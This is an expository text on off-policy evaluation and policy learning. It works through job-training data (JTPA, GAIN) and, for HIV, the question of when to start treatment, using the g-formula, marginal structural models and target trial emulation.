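In the clinic, $\beta^*$ is 0.87, close to the 90% recovry rate of treated mild patients, because those patients carry the largest weights. By the large-sample formulas, the standard error is 5.3 points with self-normalising, 4.8 with $\beta^*$ and 10.2 with plain weighting, so most of the improvement comes from using any sensible constant. Jeunen and Gupta's proof assumes bounded weights, and they still consider self-normalising a convenient default for very small samples. Where the new policy is close to the logging policy, the difference can be negligible. Estimating $\beta^*$ from the same log also reintroduces a small bias, of the same order as that of self-normalising, unless one uses cross-fitting.

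A constant cannot capture differences between contexts, so a good outcome model should do even better. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) treats the doubly robust estimator as the natural default for screening policies before an experiment. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) argues that this estimator reduces variance mainly by predicting rewards and does not address the variance of the weights themselves. It proposes a nonparametric estimator to reduce that variance.

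Many logs now come from bandit algorithms that were learning while they collected the data, like the one behind the Open Bandit Dataset. Their propensities depend on earlier rewards, so the records are not independent and the usual confidence intervals can fail. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) obtains valid intervals by self-normalising separately for each action, provided that the logging algorithm eventually settles on a stable policy. An algorithm such as LinUCB has a more basic problem, because given its history it always shows the story with the highest score. Positivity therefore fails unless the site adds some randomness to its choices.

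## Job training: from treatment effects to a rule for whom to treat

The methods in the news example estimate the value of a given policy. Choosing a policy is a further problem, which economists have studied largely with data from job training programmes. The National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study was a randomised experiment in the United States in the late 1980s. It offered two thirds of its applicants training, job-search assistance and other services for 18 months, and denied them to the rest.

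Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, used the adult records to work out which applicants a government should make eligible. The context was years of education and earnings in the year before the study. They left out race, gender and age because policy makers usually cannot use them. The reward was total earnings over the next 30 months, with and without subtracting the average cost of an offer, $774, for each person offered the programme. The action was the offer rather than attendance, because a government sets eligibility but applicants decide whether to attend. Their sample had 11,204 adults. According to *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021), the version published in 2018 used 9,223, so the published figures may differ from those below.

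### Only the sign matters

Suppose there are two actions and treatment costs $c$, in the same units as the reward. The value of a policy, net of cost, is

$$V_c(\pi)=E[Y(0)]+E\big[\pi(X)\,(\tau(X)-c)\big].$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest when the policy treats exactly those people whose conditional effect $\tau(x)$ exceeds the cost. In the clinic with 200 patients, the drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 10 in mild ones. If a course of the drug costs the equivalent of 15 points, treating only the severe patients is worth $0.60-0.5\times0.15=0.525$. Treating everyone is worth $0.65-0.15=0.50$, the same as treating nobody.

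An analyst who thresholds an estimate $\hat\tau$ instead of the true effect loses

$$E\big[\,|\tau(X)-c|\cdot \mathbf 1\{\hat\tau(X)\text{ and }\tau(X)\text{ fall on opposite sides of }c\}\,\big].$$

An estimate of 60 points for severe patients and −30 for mild ones is wrong by 40 points in both groups, yet it gives the best rule. With an estimate of 20 and 16, which is exactly right for one group and 6 points off for the other, the clinic treats everyone and loses 2.5 points per patient. Similarly, when a reinforcement learning agent takes the action with the highest estimated value in a one-step problem, errors in the estimates reduce its expected reward only if they change which action ranks highest.

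### Two routes on the JTPA data

One way to decide whom to treat is to estimate the conditional effect and treat wherever it exceeds the cost. Economists call this a plug-in rule. Another is to list the rules that would be acceptable in practice and pick the one with the highest estimated value, which Kitagawa and Tetenov call empirical welfare maximisation. They knew that the propensity was 2/3 for everyone, so they estimated each rule's value by inverse propensity weighting. They first subtracted the sample mean from all earnings, because otherwise adding a constant to everyone's earnings could change the chosen rule.

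They searched two classes of rules. A quadrant rule sets one cutoff for education and one for prior earnings, and treats people who fall on a chosen side of both. A linear rule treats people whose weighted sum of education and prior earnings passes a cutoff. The table gives the estimated gain per applicant compared with offering the programme to nobody, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

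| Rule | Share treated | Gain, no cost | Share treated | Gain after $774 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | $1,157 (513 to 1,801) | 100% | $385 (−259 to 1,028) |
| Best quadrant rule | 93% | $1,277 (519 to 2,034) | 83% | $687 (−71 to 1,445) |
| Best linear rule | 90% | $1,408 (592 to 2,225) | 90% | $712 (−107 to 1,532) |
| Plug-in, linear regression | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
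| Plug-in, kernel regression | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

Once the cost of training is included, every reported interval includes zero. The point estimates are also likely to be too high, because the same records were used both to choose the rules and to estimate their gains. The best linear rule raises the gross gain by $251 per applicant by excluding 10% of applicants, which implies that the offer would have lost each excluded person about $2,500. Some of that apparent loss is probably chance, since choosing the best-performing rule favors excluding groups that happened to do badly. Kernel regression, which estimates the effect at each point from nearby applicants, is more flexible, so it is more prone to this problem. Its rule also divides applicants into many small regions, which a public agency would struggle to apply.

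The linear regression and the linear search both produce linear rules, but the regression predicts larger effects for people with higher prior earnings, while the rule from the search favours people with lower ones. If the effect were linear, the two rules would agree in a large enough sample. Otherwise, only the search is sure to approach the best linear rule as the sample grows.

*Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2025) uses the same data to estimate the gain from the best unrestricted rule, and gives confidence intervals for that gain and for the share of people the rule would treat. The interval for the gain is wide, much like the one for the linear rule above. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026), also using these data, studies actual enrolment and uses the random offer to correct for self-selection. It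 finds that a risk-averse planner would choose nearly the same rule as a risk-neutral one.

### Ways to estimate a conditional effect

The simplest method fits one regression to treated people and another to untreated people, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. This can estimate the effect poorly, because the errors of the two regressions need not cancel. Earnings also depend on many things unrelated to the effect of training, so the effect is often a simpler function than either regression. Two-stage methods therefore fit the two regressions first, then use them to fit the effect itself.

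The DR-learner (DR for doubly robust) applies the doubly robust formula to the difference between treating and not treating, one person at a time. With $\hat\mu_a(x)$ for the predicted reward under action $a$ and $\hat e(x)$ for the propensity of treatment, each person gets the score

$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)+\frac{A_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)(1-\hat e(X_i))}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_{A_i}(X_i)\big).$$

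A second regression then predicts the scores from the context. In the clinic example, if the models are correct, a severe patient who recovered on the drug scores 0.95 and one who recovered without it scores −3.8. The scores of the 100 severe patients average 0.20, the true effect, although neither patient's score is a believable effect for an individual.

The R-learner works with residuals. Let $f(x)$ be the average reward at context $x$ under the recorded mix of actions. Then

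$$Y-f(X)=(A-e(X))\,\tau(X)+\text{noise},$$

and the method chooses the function $\tau$ that fits this equation best by least squares. For severe patients $f=0.36$ and $e=0.8$. Treated patients recovered 0.04 more often than $f$ predicts and have $A-e=0.2$, which gives an effect of 0.2. Untreated patients recovered 0.16 less often and have $A-e=-0.8$, which gives 0.2 again.

A causal forest runs the same residual regression locally, among each person's neighbours. It grows many decision trees and treats two people as neighbours if they often end up in the same leaf. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) used causal forests both to form a plug-in rule and as an input to a search over treatment rules.

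### Search as weighted classification

Athey and Wager wanted a search that also works when the propensities are unknown. They estimate the outcome and propensity models with cross-fitting, compute a doubly robust score for each person, and choose from a class $\Pi$ of acceptable rules the one that maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(2\pi(X_i)-1\big)\big(\hat\Gamma_i-c\big).$$

The first factor is $+1$ if the rule treats person $i$ and $-1$ if it doesn't. Each record therefore counts in favor of treating people like person $i$ if its score exceeds the cost, and against it if the score is below the cost. The record's weight is the absolute difference between the score and the cost. With a cost of 0.15, the clinic's records give these totals.

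| | Weight of votes for treatment | Weight of votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Mild patients | 23.3 | 28.3 |

The margins of 5 votes per 100 patients are the 5-point gaps between the effects and the cost. Finding the best rule is now a classification problem with the labels "treat" and "don't treat", in which some mistakes are worse than others. Machine learning researchers call this cost-sensitive classification. Kitagawa and Tetenov trace the link to work by Zadrozny (2003) and by Beygelzimer and Langford (2009), who turned records of treatment choices into data for an ordinary classifier.

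Swaminathan and Joachims introduced counterfactual risk minimisation in 2015 to learn policies from the logs of web systems. Their method searches for the policy with the best inverse-propensity-weighted result, minus a penalty for that result's estimated variance. Without the penalty, a search over many policies tends to pick one whose high estimate rests on a few records with very large weights.

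Outcome-weighted learning, which Zhao, Zeng, Rush and Kosorok proposed for medicine in 2012, trains a classifier to predict the treatment each patient received, weighting each patient by the reward divided by the propensity of that treatment. The classifier therefore learns to agree with the treatments of patients who did well. If we ignore cost, the severe patients in the clinic who recovered have a total weight of $32/0.8=40$ for the drug and $4/0.2=20$ against it. For mild patients the totals are 90 and 80. Negative rewards would give negative weights, so analysts usually shift the rewards first.

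An exact search is hard to compute because a small change in a rule either switches a person's treatment or does nothing. Outcome-weighted learning avoids this with a support vector machine, a classifier that minimises a smoother, convex stand-in for the number of weighted mistakes. Kitagawa and Tetenov object that this approach cannot choose from a restricted set of rules or limit how many people are treated. Athey and Wager's guarantee covers only exact searches, and they use software that finds the best shallow decision tree.

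### The guarantee and its terms

Regret here is the shortfall in average reward per person between the learned rule and the best rule in the class. Write $W(\pi)$ for a rule's true value and $W_n(\pi)$ for its estimate. Because the chosen rule has the highest estimate, its regret is at most twice the largest error $|W_n(\pi)-W(\pi)|$ over the whole class. With known propensities, Kitagawa and Tetenov turn this into

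$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\; C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}.$$

Here $M$ is the width of the range of possible rewards, $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the probability of either action, $n$ is the number of people and $C$ is a constant. The VC dimension $v$, a measure of the richness of the class, is the largest number of people whom the rules in the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. For linear rules on two variables, it is 3. Quadrupling the number of people halves the bound. No method can improve on the rate $\sqrt{v/n}$ in the worst case.

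In the worst case, many people have an effect close to the cost. They are hard to classify, but misclassifying any one of them loses little. Regret shrinks faster if there are few such people and the class contains the best unrestricted rule. If the share of people whose effect is within $t$ of the cost is at most proportional to $t^{\alpha}$, regret falls like $(v/n)^{(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$, which is $n^{-2/3}$ for $\alpha=1$ and approaches $1/n$ when there is a clear gap around the cost.

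If the propensities are unknown, Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound slows to the rate at which an analyst can estimate them. Athey and Wager, in the version of their paper published in 2021, keep the $1/\sqrt n$ rate by using doubly robust scores, provided the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough. When effects are small relative to the noise, their large-sample bound is

$$60\sqrt{\frac{S\,v}{n}},\qquad S=E\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{e(X)(1-e(X))}\right],$$

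where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the reward that context and action leave unexplained. $S$ is an average over the people in the data, so one rare group with a tiny propensity does less damage than it does through $M/\kappa$.

These formulas are much more useful for showing how regret scales than for estimating its size. The width of the first interval in the JTPA table implies that $\sigma$ is roughly $16,000. With that value, the bound for linear rules on 11,204 people is about $34,000 per person, while the gains at stake are below $2,000.

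### A test on welfare recipients

Athey and Wager tested their method on California's Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) programme, which gave welfare recipients education and help with job search. Their data cover 19,170 people in four counties, with 28 covariates, and the reward is average quarterly income over nine years. Each county ran its own randomised trial and treated between 50% and 86% of its participants. Pooling the data without recording each person's county creates confounding, because both treatment rates and incomes differed between counties. The pooled data make a good test because the true propensities are known.

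Treated people earned $208 a quarter more than untreated people in the pooled data (standard error $28). The doubly robust estimate, which adjusts for the 28 covariates but not for county, was $141 (standard error $26). With the true county propensities it was $146, so the covariates removed nearly all of the confounding. Athey and Wager then set the cost of treatment at $140 a quarter. At that cost, treating everyone was worth about the same as treating nobody, so a rule could gain only by choosing well whom to treat.

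Race and gender posed a difficulty. The trials had treated 81% of white participants and 76% of the others, and untreated white participants earned more than other untreated participants, so omitting race from the adjustment would bias the scores. But using race in the rule could be illegal. The method therefore uses race to correct the scores in the first step but excludes it from the rule. Reinforcement learning researchers do the same when they train a value estimator on information that the deployed policy won't have.

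The next table, from Athey and Wager's December 2018 draft, gives the difference in value between each rule and its exact opposite, which is twice the rule's gain over deciding by coin toss for each person. All figures are in dollars per quarter, net of cost, with standard errors of $26 in the first column and $28 in the second.

| Rule | With estimated propensities | With true propensities |
|---|---|---|
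| Causal forest, thresholded at the cost | 95 | 80 |
| Two-level tree, inverse propensity weighting | 73 | 55 |
| One-level tree, doubly robust scores | 65 | 50 |
| Two-level tree, doubly robust scores | 98 | 81 |

Unlike the JTPA estimates, these come from tenfold cross-validation, so no person's record was used to choose the rule tested on it. The two-level tree uses at most two yes-or-no facts about a person and did as well as the unrestricted forest. But the data cannot show which is better, since the forest's estimate changed to $77 in the published version, a shift six times as large as the $3 gap between forest and tree in the draft. The one-level tree was also unstable. It assigned treatment to high-school graduates in six of the ten rounds and to people with children in the other four.

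### When a better fit gives a worse rule

Suppose a clinic grades severity as 1, 2 or 3, with equal numbers of patients in each grade, and the drug's effects minus its cost are 2, 2 and 20 points. The clinic should treat everyone. The least-squares line is $9x-10$, where $x$ is the grade. It predicts −1 for grade 1, so treating only patients with a positive predicted effect denies those in grade 1 a drug that helps them. The line $x$ has more than five times the squared error but gives the right rule, because its predictions are all positive. The large effect in grade 3 makes the least-squares line so steep that it is negative at grade 1, even though any positive prediction for grade 3 would lead the clinic to treat those patients.

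Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, proved that the problem is general. For any neural network of fixed size there is some true effect for which the best-fitting network gives a worse rule than another network of the same size. Their remedy is to choose the effect estimate $g$ that minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,E\big[(\tau(X)-g(X))^2\big]-\gamma\,E\big[\mathbf 1\{g(X)>0\}\,\tau(X)\big].$$

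At $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary effect estimation, and at $\gamma=1$ it is direct policy search. For values in between, $g$ can still be read as an effect, but the point where it crosses zero moves.

They tested the method on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The estimated response probability was 0.145 under the original assignment, 0.174 when they thresholded the ordinary effect estimate, and 0.181 with $\gamma=0.98$. The paper's table shows that the reported 24% improvement is relative to the original assignment, although the text describes it as a gain over the ordinary effect estimate. The gain over thresholding is about 4%, and it is uncertain because the standard deviation across five runs was 0.0045.

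The problem arises only if the effect model is too simple or too heavily smoothed to match the true effect. Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that their method brings no improvement when the model is unrestricted. Hirano and Porter showed in 2009 that thresholding is worst-case optimal in large samples when the analyst can estimate the effect at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The case for direct search is therefore strongest when the final rule has to be simple. Even then, a flexible effect model helps because it improves the scores that the search uses.

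### Budgets, rankings and doubtful cases

Effect estimates have a practical advantage when the number of training places is uncertain. *Rank-Learner* (2026) learns only the order of people by effect, so an agency can treat the top 10% this year and the top 20% next year without refitting. If treatment has a fixed cost, the agency also needs to know where in the order the effect drops below that cost. *Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing* (2026) estimates the effects with a DR-learner and raises the threshold until the share treated fits the budget. Its confidence intervals for the value of the resulting rule require that few people have effects near the threshold, a condition that also speeds up learning.

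A direct search can also account for a limited number of places. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that if a rule selects more people than there are places, a lottery decides who gets one, and they reduce the rule's value accordingly. In medicine, a policy can also leave the choice to the doctor. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) uses effect estimates to build policies that make no recommendation when the estimate is too uncertain.

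### Effect estimators inside a bandit

A bandit algorithm must learn such a rule while treating people. It controls the propensities but can still produce an unbalanced dataset. LinUCB fits each action's reward only on the contexts where it chose that action, and those are increasingly the contexts where its early estimates favoured the action. If the reward isn't linear, the fit may be poor in other contexts. Dimakopoulou, Athey and Imbens proposed in 2017 to weight each observation inside the bandit by the inverse of its propensity, as in treatment effect estimation.

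Another approach has the bandit itself search over rules. *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning* (2024) uses a version of EXP4.P. This algorithm keeps a weight on every candidate rule, draws actions according to the weights, and updates the weights with inverse-propensity-weighted rewards. In one simulation at the recommended settings, its average reward was 1.71 during an initial phase that reduces the class of rules to a finite list, and 1.77 afterwards. Empirical welfare maximisation reached 1.89 and the best possible rule 2.00.

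## When to start HIV treatment: why repeated decisions need different adjustment

A rule for starting HIV treatment is applied at every clinic visit, using measurements that change between visits, whereas a rule for admitting people to job training is used only once, when they apply. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and the risk of illness and death rises as their number falls. Antiretroviral therapy suppresses the virus and lets the count recover. For years, though, doctors withheld it from patients without symptoms until the count, in cells per cubic millimetre of blood, fell below some threshold. Shepherd, Liu and colleagues explain in *Comparing results from multiple imputation and dynamic marginal structural models* that doctors waited because patients must take the drugs for life, the drugs are toxic, and the virus can become resistant to them. The recommended threshold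 differed between guidelines.

Under each candidate rule in *Comparative Effectiveness of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Young, Cain and colleagues, 2011), a patient starts therapy within six months of the CD4 count first dropping below $x$ or of an AIDS-defining illness, whichever comes first, where $x$ is between 200 and 500. Each value of $x$ defines a separate treatment regime, which is dynamic because the starting date depends on how the patient's count develops. Two patients following the rule with $x = 350$ may start years apart. "Start at diagnosis" is a static regime because it fixes the whole sequence of treatments in advance.

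In 2009, a study of over 17,000 patients in Canada and the United States found a substantially higher risk of death among those who deferred treatment until their CD4 count fell below 500. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of the controversy, reports that critics thought the study's methods were biased towards early treatment, and that an editorial warned that patients who chose to start early might have differed in unmeasured ways. The editorial's concern is about exchangeability. Repeated decisions create another difficulty, even if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors.

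### A confounder that treatment changes

The CD4 count is a confounder because doctors use it to decide on treatment and it predicts survival. Earlier treatment also affects it. Epidemiologists call this combination time-varying confounding affected by past treatment, or treatment-confounder feedback.

Suppose 4,000 patients face two treatment decisions, and treatment has no effect on anyone's survival. Half the patients have good underlying health and survive with probability 0.9. The other half have poor underlying health and survive with probability 0.5. Nobody records which patients are which. A coin toss decides who gets the first treatment. The clinic then measures each patient's CD4 count, which is low only in patients with poor health who did not get the first treatment. Doctors give the second treatment with probability 0.9 if the count is low and 0.1 if it is high.

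| First treatment | CD4 count | Later treatment | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Yes | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| Yes | High | No | 1,800 | 1,260 | 0.70 |
| No | High | Yes | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| No | High | No | 900 | 810 | 0.90 |
| No | Low | Yes | 900 | 450 | 0.50 |
| No | Low | No | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

The survival rate was 0.70 among patients who were always treated and 0.86 (860 of 1,000) among those who were never treated. Treatment looks harmful because doctors treated most of the patients whose count had dropped, so the never-treated group is mostly people in good health.

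Comparing patients with the same CD4 count, as one would compare patients of equal severity if there were only one decision, makes the estimate for the first treatment worse. Among patients with a high count, survival is 0.70 with the first treatment and 0.90 without it. Treatment keeps the count high in everybody, but untreated patients can have a high count only if they are in good health. The comparison is therefore between treated patients of mixed health and untreated patients who are all healthy. A regression of survival on both treatments and the CD4 count gives a correct coefficient of 0 for the later treatment but an incorrect one of −0.20 for the first. Leaving CD4 out would bias the estimate for the later treatment instead.

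HIV drugs improve survival partly by raising the CD4 count, so comparing patients with equal counts after treatment would remove some of the benefit the analyst wants to measure.

### The g-formula

The solution is to adjust for each decision using only what came before it. This requires sequential exchangeability, which means exchangeability at every decision $k$ given the history $H_k$ up to that point. Formally, for every treatment sequence $a$ under study,

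$$Y(a)\;\perp\;A_k\;\mid\;H_k ,$$

among patients who have followed the sequence so far. The condition holds in the example. The first treatment is random, and the later one depends only on the recorded count. Underlying health is hidden and strongly affects survival, but it does no damage because, unlike the unrecorded heart conditions in the 200-patient clinic, it influences treatment only through CD4.

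For two decisions, the derivation takes three lines. Let $L$ be the CD4 count between them.

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a_1,a_2)] &= E[Y(a_1,a_2)\mid A_1=a_1]\\
&=\sum_l P(L=l\mid A_1=a_1)\,E[Y(a_1,a_2)\mid A_1=a_1,L=l]\\
&=\sum_l P(L=l\mid A_1=a_1)\,E[Y\mid A_1=a_1,L=l,A_2=a_2].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line uses exchangeability at the first decision, the second averages over the count, and the third uses exchangeability at the second decision together with consistency. The formula also needs positivity, as before. It gives the correct answer for both strategies. For never treating, the result is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.70$. For always treating, every count is high, so the result is $1\times0.70=0.70$.

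This is Robins's g-formula of 1986. Ordinary adjustment would average over the CD4 counts of all 4,000 patients, three quarters of whom have a high count, and would put survival without treatment at $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.5=0.80$. The g-formula uses the counts that would occur under the regime itself. With $K$ decisions, where $x_k$ is the new information at decision $k$ and $a_k$ is whatever the regime $d$ prescribes for the history so far, it reads

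$$E[Y(d)]=\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_K}E[Y\mid x_1,a_1,\dots,x_K,a_K]\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(x_k\mid x_1,a_1,\dots,x_{k-1},a_{k-1}).$$

Real histories include viral load and many other measurements over dozens of months, so nobody can compute the sum from a table. The parametric g-formula, which Young and colleagues applied to the starting threshold, replaces it with a simulation:

1. Fit a model for each measurement, given everything before it, and a model for the outcome.
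2. Draw a patient's starting measurements from the data.
3. Set her treatment as the regime prescribes, draw her next measurements from the models, and repeat until follow-up ends.
4. Do this for many simulated patients and average their outcomes.

### Weighting a whole history

The second method gives each patient who followed the regime a weight equal to one over the probability of doing so. For a regime without randomness,

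$$W=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_k=d_k(H_k)\}}{P(A_k\mid H_k)},\qquad \hat V=\frac1n\sum_i W_iY_i .$$

In the example, an untreated patient with a high count had a probability of $0.5\times0.9$ of remaining untreated throughout, so her weight is $1/(0.5\times0.9)\approx2.22$. The 900 such patients represent 2,000. The 100 patients who stayed untreated despite a low count each have a weight of $1/(0.5\times0.1)=20$, so they also represent 2,000. The weighted survivors total $1{,}800+1{,}000=2{,}800$, or 70% of 4,000. The 200 always-treated patients each have a weight of 20, and their survival rate remains 70%. The CD4 count is used only to calculate the probability of later treatment, so the method doesn't compare survival between treated and untreated patients with equal counts.

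Few patients follow any one threshold exactly, so analysts combine the weights with a marginal structural model, which describes how the mean potential outcome varies across regimes. For thresholds it might be

$$E[Y(x)]=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2x^2,$$

which the analyst fits by weighted regression. "Structural" refers to the potential outcomes, and "marginal" to the averaging over patients' histories. The model is called dynamic if the regimes it compares are dynamic. The HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration, which pools cohorts from Europe and the United States, used weighted marginal structural models to estimate how treatment affects mortality in *The effect of combined antiretroviral therapy on the overall mortality* (2010). It had 62,760 patients, of whom 2,039 died.

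Weighting requires a model of how doctors choose treatment, while the g-formula simulates the course of the disease and so requires a model of that. If the models have no errors, the two methods agree exactly. *gfoRmula*, the documentation of a software package for the parametric g-formula, notes that they can differ when the models are somewhat wrong, as they are in practice. Young and colleagues describe the g-formula's estimates as more precise than weighted ones, but often dependent on more modelling assumptions.

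### Policy evaluation without the Markov assumption

Both methods have counterparts in reinforcement learning. Lai and Wager (2026), in *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, write the g-formula as a distribution over whole trajectories. With $h_t$ for the history before action $a_t$, and with $x_{t+1}$ and $y_t$ for the information and reward that follow it, the distribution under a policy $\pi$ is

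$$P^{\pi}=P(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(x_{t+1},y_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

Changing the policy changes only the factors $\pi_t$, not the remaining factors, which describe how patients respond. Each of those remaining factors conditions on the full history, so the formula needs no Markov assumption. The policy's value is the mean reward under $P^\pi$. The parametric g-formula is thus what reinforcement learning researchers call model-based policy evaluation, which means learning a model of the environment and then running the policy inside it.

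The weights come from dividing this distribution by the one that produced the data, in which the doctors' probabilities $p_t$ take the place of $\pi_t$. All the response factors cancel:

$$\frac{P^{\pi}}{P^{\text{data}}}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_t(a_t\mid h_t)}{p_t(a_t\mid h_t)},\qquad V(\pi)=E_{\text{data}}\!\left[\,Y\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_t(A_t\mid H_t)}{p_t(A_t\mid H_t)}\right].$$

This is per-trajectory importance sampling. Its weights become extremely variable over long horizons.

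The worked example also shows how compressing the history can bias an estimate. Suppose a researcher uses the current CD4 count as the state and leaves out the first treatment. She then pools high-count patients who had the first treatment with those who did not. Survival in that state is 0.767, both for the 300 who then got the later treatment and for the 2,700 who did not. Her estimate is therefore 0.767 for always treating and $0.5\times0.767+0.5\times0.5=0.633$ for never treating, so a useless drug appears to raise survival by 13 percentage points. The current count is an inadequate state because a high count means something different after treatment than without it. Adding whether the patient has been treated would fix the state here, but in hospital data the missing variable is seldom so easy to identify.

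### Emulating the trial one would have liked to run

Adjustment helps little if the comparison starts at the wrong time. An analyst who follows patients from the day they start treatment gives late starters an advantage, because those who fell ill or died while waiting never enter the late group. *How to estimate the effect of treatment duration on survival outcomes* (Hernán, 2018) illustrates a related error, called immortal time bias, with 12 people who take aspirin for two years, for one year or not at all. Aspirin has no effect in the example, and three quarters die within two years under each plan. But only two of the three people who take aspirin for both years die, because anyone who dies in the first year cannot take it for two.

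A randomised trial avoids this problem because someone assigned to two years of aspirin who dies after six months has followed the plan and counts in that group. Target trial emulation applies the same approach to existing records. The analyst specifies the trial that would answer the question, including who is eligible, which strategies it compares and when follow-up begins, and then imitates it with the data. Hernán does this in three steps.

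1. **Cloning.** At time zero, make one copy of each person for every strategy consistent with her data so far. Eight of the 12 people start aspirin, and each gets a copy in the one-year group and another in the two-year group.
2. **Censoring.** End a copy's follow-up when the person departs from its strategy. In the two-year group, three of the eight copies drop out because those people stopped after a year.
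3. **Weighting.** Correct for the selection that censoring introduces. Of the five remaining copies, four died, which gives a risk of 0.80. Six people had survived the first year and half of them continued, so the three who continued count double. The two who died in the first year count once. The weighted risk is 6/8, the correct 0.75.

In *When to Start Treatment?*, Cain, Robins and colleagues (2010) applied this idea to CD4 thresholds using records from French hospitals. They compared 31 regimes, with thresholds from 200 to 500 in steps of 10, and considered starting treatment either at once or within three months of crossing the threshold.

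For example, a patient might have successive counts of 480, 420 and 370 and start treatment at the third. Without a grace period, her copies for thresholds 490 and 500 end at the first count, because those regimes required her to start then. The six copies for thresholds from 430 to 480 end at the second count for the same reason. When she starts at 370, the 18 copies for thresholds of 370 and below end because she has started too early for them. Five copies remain, for thresholds from 380 to 420. If she had died untreated after the second count, her death would have counted against every threshold of 420 or below. In this way, the method counts deaths during the wait against starting late. Standard errors must be computed with all copies of one person as a single unit, because the copies are not extra patients.

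### What the cohorts found

*When to initiate combined antiretroviral therapy to reduce mortality and AIDS-defining illness* (Cain, Logan and colleagues, 2011), written for the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration, was the main application. Cain and colleagues began with 20,971 untreated patients who had CD4 counts of at least 500 and had never had an AIDS-defining illness. The analysis included the 8,392 whose count later fell into the range from 200 to 499. NEJM Clinician reports that 460 of these patients developed an AIDS-defining illness or died during a median of 12 months. Cain and colleagues fitted a dynamic marginal structural model to the weighted records.

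Compared with starting at 500, waiting until 350 raised the rate of AIDS or death by 38%, and waiting until 200 raised it by 90%. Mortality alone was practically the same at 350 as at 500. It was 20% higher at 200, with a confidence interval that just included no difference.

Young and colleagues used data from the same collaboration to show how to apply the parametric g-formula to the question. Lodi, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative effectiveness of immediate antiretroviral therapy versus CD4-based initiation in HIV-positive individuals*, later applied the method to 55,826 people from these cohorts and added immediate treatment as a third strategy. Over seven years, waiting for a CD4 count below 350 raised the estimated risk of AIDS or death by 20% compared with starting immediately, but shortened mean survival by only five days.

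### The START trial

Meanwhile, the START trial, reported in *Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy in Early Asymptomatic HIV Infection* (INSIGHT START Study Group, 2015), enrolled 4,685 untreated adults with CD4 counts above 500 at 215 sites in 35 countries. It randomly assigned them either to start therapy immediately or to wait until the count fell to 350, AIDS developed, or another condition such as pregnancy required treatment. The main outcome combined serious AIDS-related events, other serious illness such as heart disease and cancer, and death from any cause.

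After a mean follow-up of three years, 42 patients in the immediate group and 96 in the deferred group had had such an event. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur in the two groups, was 0.43. Twelve patients in the immediate group and 21 in the deferred group died, too few to establish a difference. In May 2015 the trial's monitoring board judged the question answered and recommended offering therapy to everyone.

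The table shows the rate or risk under later treatment relative to earlier treatment in the three studies, with 95% confidence intervals. The START figures are the inverses of the published hazard ratios.

| Study | Comparison | Death | AIDS or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cain and colleagues, weighting | 350 against 500 | 1.01 (0.84–1.22) | 1.38 (1.23–1.56) |
| Cain and colleagues, weighting | 200 against 500 | 1.20 (0.97–1.48) | 1.90 (1.67–2.15) |
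| Lodi and colleagues, g-formula | 500 against immediate | 1.02 (1.01–1.02) | 1.06 (1.06–1.07) |
| Lodi and colleagues, g-formula | 350 against immediate | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) | 1.20 (1.17–1.23) |
| START, randomised | 350 against immediate | 1.7 (0.9–3.6) | 2.3 (1.6–3.3), including other serious illness |

All three favour earlier treatment, but the trial's effect is much larger. The studies addressed overlapping but different questions. Cain and colleagues began follow-up after a patient's CD4 count had dropped below 500, so they could not learn what happens to people who delay treatment while their count is above 500. In START, 68% of the main events occurred while the patient's latest count was above 500, so much of the difference the trial detected arose in a period the 2011 analysis left out.

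The 2015 cohort study did include immediate treatment, but half its patients had a CD4 count of 376 or less at diagnosis. Anyone diagnosed below 350 would start straight away under all three strategies, which pulls the average difference towards zero. The trial and cohort patients also faced different diseases. Tuberculosis accounted for 20 of the 50 serious AIDS-related events in START's deferred group, and most of the trial's tuberculosis cases were in Africa, whereas the cohorts came from high-income countries.

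Differences in how the outcome was defined do not explain the gap. For serious AIDS-related events alone, the rate in START was 3.6 times as high with deferral, so the trial's broader outcome understated how far its result was from the cohorts'. Lodi and colleagues note that they estimated a smaller benefit for AIDS than recent trials did. Residual confounding, which Cain and colleagues list as a limitation, may explain some of the shortfall, but the published comparisons cannot separate its effect from that of differences in design. The very narrow intervals of the g-formula analysis are not reassuring, because they assume that its models of the disease are right. Lodi, Phillips and colleagues therefore argue in *Effect Estimates in Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* that researchers should make a trial and a cohort answer the same question before comparing their estimates.

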